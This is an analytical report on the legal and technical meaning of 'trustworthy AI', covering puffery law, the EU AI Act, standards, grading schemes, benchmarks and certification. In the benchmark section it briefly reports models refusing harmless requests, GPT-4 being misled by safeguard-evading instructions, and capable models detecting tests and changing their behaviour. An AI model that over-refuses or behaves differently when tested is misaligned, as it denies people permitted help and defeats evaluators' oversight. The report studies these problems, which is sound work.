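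Other parts of the directive come closer to AI ethics. Traders must not mislead consumers about social characteristics, which now include respect for human rights and equal treatment, although authorities have to judge each case separately. The rules on sustainability labels also cover voluntary quality marks that promote a product by its social characteristics, so a private seal for "ethical AI" might need independent certification, but only the EU's Court of Justice could settle that. These rules all protect consumers, so they would not cover the maker of the triage program, which sells to hospitals.

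### Rewriting "we develop AI responsibly"

The hypothetical triage program caught only 80% of the urgent patients who spoke through an interpreter. Suppose its maker wants to replace "we develop AI responsibly" with a claim a court could find false.

| Step | Statement | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "We develop AI responsibly." | Nothing in particular |
| 1. Name an activity | "We test our triage program for fairness before we sell it." | Evidence that nobody tested it |
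| 2. Say what the activity was | "Before we sold the program, we measured how many urgent patients it caught among those who spoke through an interpreter, and among everyone else." | Test records without these measurements |
| 3. Report the result | "It caught at least 95% of urgent patients in each group." | The maker's own figure of 80% |

The first rewriting resembles Cigna's "policies and procedures". It describes something, but almost any test would satisfy it, and the manufacturer decides what counts as fairness. The second is much easier to check, but it is also true of this manufacturer, which knew about the weakness before the sale. A hospital that read it would learn that somebody had looked for a problem, but not that they had found one.

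Only the last statement is false. It reports a past result, so the manufacturer could not defend it as a prediction or an expression of hope. A hospital choosing a triage program would care about that result. An investor who sued for fraud would also have to prove that the manufacturer knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which should not be hard if the manufacturer had the 80% figure in its files.

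The final sentence covers only one test of one program, whereas "responsibly" seemed to cover everything the company does. It would take many such sentences to replace the word, and they would still leave out whatever the company had not thought to measure, but a hospital could act on each of them.

### A reason to stay vague

A cautious lawyer would probably recommend the original sentence. If the company says only that it is responsible, a court will seldom find the statement false, though a bad product may embarrass the company. Giving a figure invites a lawsuit whenever the figure is wrong, and even an honest mistake can be expensive to defend. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2019) observed that the judges in the Cigna case had "effectively offered companies guidance" on how to describe their compliance policies. The law on puffery thus gives companies another reason, besides public criticism,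 to avoid definite promises.

Companies can overcome the incentive to be vague. GitLab counted its features and Anthropic advertised multiples of usage, presumably because such numbers sell products. Companies could be just as precise about how their products treat different groups of patients if hospitals refused to buy without those figures.

Judges also have a good reason for the rule. If every lapse made a code of ethics fraudulent, careful companies would write shorter codes, and shareholders would sue over misconduct that other laws already punish. The rule works badly only when people do rely on the general words, which companies presumably publish to impress someone. Critics object that judges often decide whether people relied on the words without evidence of how anyone read them.

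Some judges have accepted that general words can mislead in context. Investors in the jewellery company Signet alleged that its codes of conduct promised merit-based decisions and protection from harassment, while senior managers harassed women who worked for them. Signet asked the court to dismiss these claims because of the Cigna ruling. In *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig* (2019), Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused. According to A&O Shearman, she held that the Cigna ruling had not made all codes of conduct immune. Pomerantz, a law firm that argues for such claims, quotes her view that the ruling "did not purport to change the well-established law" on which statements matter to investors.

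The same could happen with an AI label. Suppose a hospital's buyer asks whether the triage program works for patients who need an interpreter, and the salesman, who has seen the figure of 80%, replies that it is "trustworthy AI". The phrase would be puffery on a poster, but as an answer to her question it means that the program works for these patients, and a court could reasonably find that claim false.

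## Trustworthiness defined by law and standards

A buyer's question can give "trustworthy" a definite meaning within one conversation. Legislators and standards committees can set a word's meaning in advance for everyone. EU law does this for "extra virgin" olive oil, a label that would otherwise be little more than praise. The oil may contain no more than 0.8% free acid, and a panel of trained tasters must find no defects in it. People can check the acidity whether or not they like olive oil, and a producer whose oil fails must sell it under another name.

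For "extra virgin" olive oil, it is clear who decides whether the term applies, what evidence they use, and what happens if it doesn't apply. Four sets of official documents apply "trustworthy" to AI, but none is as clear on all three points.

### Four official uses

One aim of the EU's AI Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 1*. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but "trustworthy" is not one of them. The Act comes closest to explaining the word in *Recital 27*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recitals help readers interpret a law but impose no duties. This one recalls the EU guidelines and lists the HLEG's seven requirements, which it calls "non-binding ethical principles". Under *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

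Those rules contain most of the duties. High-risk systems include software that selects job applicants and software that ranks emergency patients, so they would include the hypothetical triage program. Its maker would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, tell hospitals about the program's limits, make human oversight possible, and ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy". Under the Act alone, the maker would check its own compliance, but a program that also counts as a medical device may need an outside assessor. Authorities could later demand the documents, take the program off the market, and fine the maker up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

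An authority would cite the missing records or the poor accuracy. No one would have to decide whether the program was trustworthy. A judge might use Article 1 to interpret an unclear rule, because EU courts often consider a law's purpose. But the maker would have the same list of duties if Article 1 had promoted "safe" or "beneficial" AI instead.

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI terminology standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". This excludes any system whose maker can't show that it does what people expect. But somebody still has to choose whose expectations count. A hospital that expected the triage program to catch 95% of urgent patients got that result, but patients who spoke through an interpreter presumably expected the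 same care as everyone else and didn't get it.

The ISO/IEC definition also favours a maker who lowers expectations, much as Hawley's account of trustworthiness favours people who promise hardly anything. Calling a system trustworthy in this sense expresses very little approval. If the buyer's expectations are the ones that count, a secret police force could verify that its surveillance software meets all its expectations, and its victims could agree that the software is trustworthy by this definition.

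In its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead lists the characteristics of trustworthy systems: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and "fair with harmful bias managed". A developer can manage a bias without removing it, so the last characteristic does not settle how much bias may remain. NIST expects each organisation to balance the characteristics for its own use of AI, and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. The framework is voluntary, but other authorities can attach consequences to it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, for instance, a company that follows NIST's companion document on generative AI can escape liability for a violation it finds through its own internal review.

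JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to accompany the AI Act. It first planned a single document on trustworthiness. An early description from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, described it as setting requirements for the "characteristics of trustworthiness of AI systems". StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* presented it as an entry point to more detailed standards on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and other matters. The committee has since divided the document into three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft of Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, issued in May 2026, defines 26 terms, including "harm", "event" and "provider", but not "trustworthiness".

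| | Who decides | On what evidence | What follows if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Usually the provider (the maker or seller), then the authorities | Technical documents, tests, logs | Correction, withdrawal or a fine, once the rules apply |
| ISO/IEC definition | Whoever chooses the stakeholders and their expectations | Anything that verifies those expectations | Nothing, unless a contract or law uses the definition |
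| NIST framework | The organisation that uses it | Its own tests and records | Nothing from NIST |
| JTC 21 standards | The provider or an auditor | The tests and documents that each standard requires | The provider has to prove in some other way that it obeys the Act |

Only the ISO/IEC standard defines "trustworthiness", and that standard is the most general of the four. In the AI Act and the JTC 21 drafts, the detail comes from requirements that would be the same without the word.

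### Human oversight, from guideline to draft standard

The human oversight requirement shows how much detail legislators and committees can add to a principle. The HLEG included it in the EU guidelines and in ALTAI, its list of questions for developers. Legislators made it Article 14 of the AI Act. JTC 21 has made it Part 3 of the trustworthiness framework, which Germany's standards body published as a draft in August (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)).

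| | EU guidelines and ALTAI | AI Act, Article 14 | Draft standard, Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Is there a "stop button"? | A stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state | A clause on moving to a safe state |
| Overruling it | People can intervene in decisions or monitor them | An overseer can disregard, override or reverse a result | A separate clause for each of the three |
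| Relying on it too much | Could users come to do this? | Overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency | Clauses on awareness and on testing |
| Identifying people at a distance | No separate rule on checking matches | At least two people must confirm a match, with some exceptions | Clauses on the reviewers' independence and competence |

Article 14 sets only one numerical threshold, which is that two people must confirm a match. An inspector can count the people, whatever she thinks of face recognition. Most of the article is less definite: people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and their powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate". A manufacturer and a nurses' union could agree on every detail of an emergency department and still disagree about whether one nurse can effectively oversee a program that ranks 300 patients a day.

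The draft standard has clauses that would help to settle such a dispute, including ones on the time available to react, overload, and what to do if nobody can intervene in time. A standard for every industry can hardly set a number of seconds, because a driver may have one second to react and a laboratory technician an hour. The provider will probably have to choose the figure, but once it has written one down, an inspector can test whether a nurse is able to react within that time.

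The logging draft treats an open word similarly. Others must be able to trace the system's workings to a degree "appropriate to its intended purpose", and the provider must decide what that degree is. On its own, that phrase would exclude very little, but the draft adds a table of questions about each hazard the provider has identified. One question is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. The death of a patient whom the triage program ranked too low is irreversible, so the manufacturer would have to keep the logs for that long even if it thought a month was appropriate. However, this requirement applies only if the provider has identified the hazard.

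Article 14 narrows one part of the HLEG's idea, the "human in command". In the EU guidelines, this person decides when and how to use a system in a particular situation and also watches its wider effects, including those on society. Article 14 keeps the power to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", but the oversight it requires is meant to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures listed in the draft also concern the running of the system: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. The nurses could overrule the triage program for individual patients, but Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to check whether it was putting nurses out of work.

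The maker can also pass the work of oversight to the user. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German engineering association, explains that providers must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Having a nurse reassess everyone who needs an interpreter would be a measure of the second kind. In such cases, a clause in the draft limits the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after precautions. Without some limit, a manufacturer could sell a program that misses a fifth of these patients and rely on the hospital's staff to find them.

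### When a standard counts in law

A standard affects a company's legal position only after the European Commission has accepted it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the Act, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This helps the provider, who no longer has to argue about what "appropriate" means, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

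By early October 2026 the committee had finished little of this. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 18 JTC 21 documents published and 35 in preparation. Most of the documents that would support the high-risk rules were still drafts.

| Standard | Position by early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Adopted in July |
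| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft, open for comments from May |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft, open for comments from May |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | In preparation in July |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft, open for comments from 7 August to 7 October |

The quality management standard was adopted on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow it and still sell an inaccurate system. The catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, still marked it "Not Harmonized", and the Commission does not appear to have accepted any of the five standards yet. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers interim advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it intends to revise as the standards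 develop.

The shortage of time may affect the wording. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as "an exceptional and temporary measure", delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the response to the draft was positive. Comments on the draft would then influence only the next version. If the measure applies to the oversight standard, a phrase that someone objected to this summer as too vague may still become part of the standard.

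The committee's membership also matters, because its members decide what the Act's open-ended terms will mean in practice. Trade unions take part, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the Commission received the draft on risk management before the public did. But the European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint from people who had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, so a patient would have to pay to find out what it requires.

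### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The most thorough criticism of the Act's use of "trustworthy" is that it has quietly replaced one idea with another. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt examined the Commission's proposal of 2021. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. The Commission wants people to use AI and thinks that a lack of trust is holding them back.
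2. It therefore wants high-risk systems to be trustworthy, and to ensure this it requires an assessment before they go on the market.
3. The assessment depends on whether the system's remaining risks are acceptable.
4. In effect, then, a trustworthy system is one whose risks somebody has judged acceptable.

They found the notion of acceptable risk in the EU guidelines, but not in the Commission's White Paper of 2020. The HLEG had wanted developers to prevent "unacceptable harm", and it asked in its pilot questions whether they could tell if a system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". So the Commission did not invent the idea, but gave it more weight than the HLEG had.

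The third step oversimplifies slightly, because a system whose risks are acceptable would still fail the assessment if it kept no logs or came without instructions. But the legislators included those duties mainly to control risk, and the final Act still requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". This wording doesn't specify who judges, but in practice it will usually be the provider. The maker of the triage program would therefore decide whether missing 20 of every 100 urgent patients who need an interpreter is acceptable. That decision depends on values at least as much as on engineering, and the patients have no part in it.

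Laux and colleagues also ask whether the law could make people trust AI. Surveys have found that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to accept the risk, but researchers disagree about which causes which. If trust leads to acceptance, people need to trust the AI Act before it can reassure them about AI, but if acceptance leads to trust, their experience of AI will matter more than the law.

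To find out what influences trust, the researchers searched two research databases in April 2022 for work on AI, trust and the public sector. They found 541 publications and kept 71, of which 38 mostly argued about what should be done and 33 were mostly empirical. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, they concluded that the sources of trust vary widely between settings, so uniform rules are unlikely to produce trust everywhere. They recommended involving the public in assessing risk, for example by putting laypeople on risk assessment boards.

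The review supports their doubts about producing trust, but it cannot show that the Act defines trustworthiness badly. In one of their examples, public mistrust of scientists seems to have grown when the UK required annual reports to Parliament on experiments with animals. The requirement failed if the aim was trust, but it may have succeeded if the aim was well-placed trust, since people might have learned something that justified their mistrust.

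Their other objection is that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time, so nobody can establish it before a product goes on sale. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to manage risks for as long as a system is in use and to monitor it after the sale. The legislators also added a right to an explanation of some decisions, and a duty on public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before using it. But a patient who receives an explanation still has no say in deciding which risks were acceptable.

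Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, read the Act more favourably. In their view, it creates a system of governance that assigns "proxies of trustworthiness" on the basis of risk. These are signs that people can go by when they can't examine a system themselves. One such proxy is the CE marking, with which a provider declares that its product conforms to EU law. A nurse who uses a marked program relies on the provider's assurance and on the regulators who supervise the provider, as well as on the software.

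This is a good reply to the charge of confusion, because a proxy need not be the same thing as what it indicates. A driving licence is a proxy for safe driving, although passing a twenty-minute test is not the same as driving carefully for a lifetime. But a proxy is useful only if it usually accompanies what it indicates, and there will be no evidence that these proxies do until authorities have enforced the high-risk rules for some years. Ho and Caals themselves do not expect the proxies to be adequate while companies are still testing systems under supervision or in real conditions. They think trust should be participatory in those cases, which brings them fairly close to their opponents.

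In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel sees a different substitution. Lawyers who wrote about privacy used to ask whether companies deserved trust, but policymakers now ask whether AI systems do. She grants that a system is easier to standardise and audit than a company, but thinks this focus overlooks the power of AI companies and people's vulnerability to it. Her criticism applies better to the phrase "trustworthy AI" than to the AI Act, which imposes its duties and fines on companies and other organisations. It does apply to the content of those duties, since a company could meet all of them and still have enormous influence over hospitals.

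### Old praise for a narrower description

If the critics are right, the EU has made a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, keeping the praise in "trustworthy" but applying the word to systems that meet a narrower description. The description is certainly narrower than the HLEG's. Most of the HLEG's seven requirements have some binding counterpart in the high-risk rules, but societal and environmental well-being has very little, and the legislators left the environmental effects of AI systems largely to voluntary codes of conduct. A system that wasted a lot of energy could satisfy every high-risk rule, and its maker could cite a law that promotes "trustworthy" AI.

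The AI Act, however, never explicitly defines "trustworthy". The word appears as praise in Article 1 and the duties come many pages later, but no sentence equates the two. Stevenson's speaker announced what "culture" truly means, so his neighbours could disagree with him, whereas anyone who objects to the Act's definition must first reconstruct it, as Laux and colleagues did. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) also points out that the Act is meant to promote trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust.

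A narrower meaning can be an improvement. "Extra virgin" describes much less than a cook means by good oil, and shoppers benefit from the narrower definition. A requirement to improve well-being would be very hard to enforce, and a company could reasonably object to being fined for failing to improve society. But a narrow definition can mislead buyers who take "trustworthy" in its broad sense. A seller can avoid this by saying that a program "meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements", which is much more informative than "trustworthy".

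### What the law requires in late 2026

Those requirements do not yet bind any seller. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. In the regulation's first recital, the legislators repeated that the Act promotes "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

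The Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, are now its clearest binding rules. The European Union added to them through the Omnibus. From December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Whether the person consented is a question of fact. But the ban also covers general image generators that can foreseeably produce such images, unless their makers have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and that phrase is open to interpretation.

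Another change made the duty on AI literacy easier to satisfy. In 2024 the legislators required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now require only measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and no organisation has to guarantee any specific level. "Sufficient" was vague, but an inspector could have found that a hospital's staff fell short of it if they knew nothing about the program they were using. Under the new wording, the hospital could defend itself by showing that it had offered them a course.

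For some products, the postponement will last beyond the new dates. A provider that has lawfully sold even one copy of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. (Under the Act of 2024, systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Suppose the maker of the triage program sells it to one private hospital in November 2027. It can keep selling the program without fixing its weakness with patients who speak through an interpreter, but if it redesigns the program to catch more of them, it may have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

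## Scores, benchmarks and quality marks for trustworthy AI

A hospital that buys the triage program before the high-risk rules apply could ask the program's maker for a score or a quality mark. Somebody would first have to operationalise "trustworthy", which means specifying what observations would show whether the word applies. ALTAI supplied questions for this purpose, but no way to turn the answers into a result. Engineers have since written grading schemes, computer scientists have built tests for language models, and several organisations have begun to award certificates.

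### From a value to a grade

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out a detailed grading scheme, which the German engineering association VDE published as VDE SPEC 90012. Experts from universities and companies such as Bosch, Siemens and SAP helped develop it. "VCIO" stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels that lead from a general word to something an assessor can look for.

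| Level | Example | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | One of five, with transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability |
| Criterion | Assuring fairness during development | One of three under fairness |
| Indicator | Are there metrics to track fairness? | One of seven under this criterion |
| Observable | A single metric is in place | Grade E |

Grades run from A to G. On this indicator, a developer with no fairness metric gets a G, and a developer with several gets a D. For an A, the metrics must match the developer's own definition of fairness throughout the system's life, and the developer must have worked them out with the people affected and published them.

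One typical metric in the specification is the "equal distribution of false negatives". For the triage program, a false negative is an urgent patient it fails to rank as urgent. Its maker knows that it misses 20% of urgent patients who speak through an interpreter and about 2% of the others. Knowing these rates counts as having one metric, so the maker gets an E. An assessor could confirm that rating from the maker's files, whatever she thinks of automated triage.

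But the grade depends on whether the maker measures the difference between the groups, not on its size. A program that missed 2% of both groups would also get an E. If the maker also compared false alarms, the program's grade would rise to a D without any benefit to patients. Other indicators cover how the maker tested the system and whether it copes with changing conditions, but none covers how often its results are right.

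The assessor works back up from observables to a value by turning the letters into scores, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. She averages the indicator scores under each criterion, rounds the result, and then does the same with the criteria under each value. For example, if the scores of the seven indicators for fairness during development add up to 22, the average is 3.1, which rounds to 3, a D.

The other two criteria under fairness are working conditions, both for the people who label data and in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. If the maker gets an A for both, its three scores are 3, 0 and 0. They average 1, so the hospital sees a B for fairness. A maker that had done nothing about fairness during development, and got a G for that criterion, could still get a C for fairness overall.

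Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote an earlier report's statement that each level requires new value judgements, and they do not claim to have deduced the criteria from the values. Hospital staff who read "Fairness: B" will probably think of fairness to patients, although the rating also covers electronic waste. Including waste is defensible, since the people who live near the dump have a complaint about fairness too.

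Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project, told VDE (2022) that the energy labels on household appliances had served as the model. In later slides, Hallensleben (2023) gave "Privacy A, Transparency D" and "Fairness B" as an example of a result. Keeping the letters separate helps a buyer who cares most about privacy, because that grade is visible. But a refrigerator's letter depends mainly on how much electricity it uses for its size, while the fairness letter combines up to twelve answers about quite different things.

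The scheme also sets no minimum grade, so a product with five Gs would have a valid description. Buyers and governments can set their own minimums. A hospital could, for example, refuse any program graded below C for reliability.

### Two systems with the same average

Combining scores is difficult even when every score is accurate. Suppose system A scores 0.7 out of 1 on each of the HLEG's seven requirements, while system B scores 0.8 on six and 0.1 on the seventh. Both systems average 0.7.

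| Rule | System A | System B | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 0.7 | 0.7 | Neither |
| At least 0.5 on every requirement | Passes | Fails | A |
| Lowest score | 0.7 | 0.1 | A |
| Middle score (the median) | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| Number of scores of 0.75 or more | 0 | 6 | B |

An average lets strength on one requirement make up for weakness on another. That may be reasonable if B recommends songs and its weak point is human oversight. If B ranks emergency patients and its weak point is safety, no hospital should accept good privacy as a substitute. A minimum score for each requirement prevents this, but somebody has to choose the minimum. With a minimum of 0.75, A would fail on all seven requirements and B on only one.

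Weights raise the same problem. If the seventh requirement counts double, B's average falls to about 0.63 and A's stays at 0.7. All these calculations also assume that 0.7 for transparency is as good as 0.7 for safety, although the two have no common unit.

The choice of rule is therefore a value judgement. Two inspectors could agree on all fourteen scores and still disagree about which system is more trustworthy, because one of them cares most about the worst result. Publishing the rule doesn't remove that judgement, but it lets others see it and recalculate the overall result with a different rule.

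The VDE scheme has this problem within its values, although it never combines the five letter grades into one. One of the three privacy criteria covers only compliance with the EU's data protection law. An organisation that breaks that law gets a G, or 6 points, on this criterion. If it gets an A on the other two, its average is 2, which is a C for privacy. Under the HLEG's definition, an unlawful system cannot be trustworthy, however good it is otherwise.

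Hauschke and Hildebrandt did include a rule that could prevent such results within a criterion. If an indicator is important enough to be a "negative anchor", a G on it means a G for the whole criterion. But none of the indicators in their tables is a negative anchor, and the rule does not apply when an assessor combines criteria into a value.

### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers usually test language models, the programs behind chatbots, on sets of scored tasks called benchmarks. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Boxin Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxic language, stereotypes, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with instructions written to get round its safeguards, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely.

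*TrustLLM* (2024) named eight principles of trustworthiness and tested 16 models on six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It did not test transparency or accountability. Some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests, which shows how a model can improve its safety score by becoming less useful.

COMPL-AI, which researchers in Switzerland and Bulgaria published in October 2024, turned the requirements of the EU's AI Act into technical tests and applied them to 12 models. It grouped the tests under six of the HLEG's seven requirements, leaving out accountability. *TrustGen* (2025), whose team included TrustLLM researchers, extended testing to programs that make or interpret images. It also generates new test cases, so that a model cannot do well just by having seen the answers in training.

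Neither TrustLLM nor COMPL-AI tests accountability, and with good reason, since asking a model questions cannot show who will be accountable to a patient when the model is wrong. A benchmark of "trustworthiness" therefore leaves out the part that depends on people and institutions, which some philosophers think is the only part that should be called trustworthiness.

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the general problem of whether a test measures what it is named for. In one of DecodingTrust's fairness tests, the model predicts from old US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the predictions for men and women are compared. A large difference would be a bad sign, but a nurse can learn very little from a small one about how a program will rank patients who speak through an interpreter.

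The machine ethics tests mostly show whether a model can recognise which actions people consider wrong. Passing them doesn't show that a model is trustworthy, since a con man could easily pass too. He needs to know what his victims would object to.

To establish a test's construct validity, researchers have to show that it covers the relevant kinds of behaviour, agrees with other good measures of the same thing, predicts what happens in use, and does not measure something else. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general ability. A company could therefore present a merely more capable model as a safer one.

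Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, add three complaints. Benchmarks usually test a model rather than the hospital or bank that uses it. They test it at one moment, although both the model and its users may change. And the most capable models can increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. The third complaint is the most damaging to construct validity, because the results would then show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

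Benchmarks are still useful. Anyone can repeat a published test and find that a company reported the wrong score, and comparing models on the same tasks is much better than comparing their makers' descriptions of them. Most of the problems with validity come from the tests' names. One test could accurately be called "Difference in predicted income between men and women", though that name would be less useful for marketing.

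### What the available tools cover

The OECD keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, including bias-detection software, checklists, training courses, and trust or quality marks. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, studied all 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025, of which only 24 were marks.

Transparency was the most common aim of the tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Most tools were either technical, such as software libraries, or procedural, such as assessment forms. Educational tools were the rarest kind.

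The marks mostly covered testing a finished system and monitoring it in use, with much less guidance on designing the system or collecting its data. The catalogue listed data scientists, developers and business leaders as their most common users, and regulators and other public bodies much less often. For the triage program, such a mark might reveal the gap between the two groups of patients, but only after the engineers had trained the program on too few people who need an interpreter.

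Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the OECD's classification without checking the entries themselves, and that their results depend on what the OECD chose to include. The border between transparency and explainability is also unclear, so some of the shortage of explainability tools may come from how people labelled them. Ordinary security software protects AI systems too, but presumably few suppliers would submit it to a catalogue for trustworthy AI.

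A count of tools doesn't show how many people use them or whether they work, so forty tools for measuring bias might be less useful than one good tool that everybody used. The researchers also conclude that companies use the marks to regulate themselves. Their evidence is mainly that the marks are aimed at people inside companies. This is weak evidence, because accounting rules are aimed at accountants and outsiders still audit the accounts. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to find out who decides whether a company gets each mark.

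### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think independent bodies should make that decision. Their proposal, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, depends on a distinction between two terms that people often use interchangeably. In their usage, "responsible AI" refers to an organisation's internal processes, and "trustworthy AI" to real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify. They compare this with a car, which buyers trust because it has passed safety tests and somebody tracks accidents after the sale, not because the dealer recommends it.

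This definition sharpens the ordinary difference between the words, since companies mostly use "responsible" to praise their own conduct. It also means there are cases where each word doesn't apply. A company that never tests its products is not responsible, and a program that harms patients is not trustworthy even if its maker completed every form. But the definition is stricter than the HLEG's, whose seven requirements include processes such as documentation and oversight.

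The argument for certification is mainly economic:

1. Buyers cannot tell a carefully made AI system from a careless one whose maker uses the same words.
2. They therefore discount everybody's claims.
3. A company that spends money on safety cannot charge more for it, so it has less reason to spend the money.
4. A certificate from an independent body would let buyers recognise the better system and reward its maker.

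The first three steps apply the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, in which bad cars, or "lemons", drive out good ones. They explain why a thin label harms honest companies as well as customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and investors may say they value responsibility without paying for it, but they have little reason to understate their own expertise.

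The researchers doubt that publishing more information would solve the problem without a certificate, because a company that admits a weakness helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it. A company can avoid both risks by keeping quiet.

The researchers used public documents to rate ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, NIST's framework and IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme from an engineers' association. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, though nobody would expect an electrical safety mark to show that an appliance improves its owner's life. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for consumers, got the top rating for giving the market a clear signal. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they favour instruments that resemble the proposal.

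The researchers ask about benefits because a system that carries risks and does no good should not be in use, even if the risks are small. Under their proposal, a certifier would monitor the triage program in hospitals and might check whether urgent patients see a doctor sooner than before.

The proposed certificate would have several levels, like LEED, the American rating system for green buildings. A LEED building must meet some basic conditions. It also earns points for energy, water, materials and so on, and does not need a perfect score on any of them. An AI system that is safe and transparent but too new to have long-term results could get a certificate at the lowest level and move up as evidence accumulated.

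According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, the lowest level would use evidence that many responsible organisations already produce, such as evaluations, monitoring logs and governance documents. This solves a practical problem but weakens the distinction on which the proposal depends, because much of that evidence is about process. A system could therefore be certified as trustworthy before anyone had seen the outcomes that are supposed to make it trustworthy.

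Another difficulty is who decides what counts as a benefit. The researchers want affected communities to help define it, but they also want standard results that buyers can compare, and these aims conflict. If patients in one town care most about waiting times and patients in another about interpreters, two certificates at the same level will mean different things. If the certifier uses one definition for everyone, someone else is again deciding what counts as a benefit to patients.

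The researchers also answer critics of their proposal who prefer legislation, saying that laws are slow to pass and set only a minimum, which certificates can supplement. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent bodies to verify AI systems. Other critics think buyers won't care about certificates, and the researchers concede that a certificate does little unless buyers, investors and insurers use it. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customers' data, which spread because large customers demanded it from their suppliers. That example is encouraging for certification, but those customers had an obvious interest in protecting their own data, whereas a hospital that buys the triage program has less at stake than a patient the program misses.

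### What people infer from a label

Whether certificates help also depends on how people interpret them, which researchers have begun to test. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 others. Survey participants said a label would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label can ease worries about data protection but does less to ease worries about performance.

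Other results are less favourable. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, although trust rose among those who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these least. People seem to want the reassurance before they know what it means, which should worry anyone who designs certificates.

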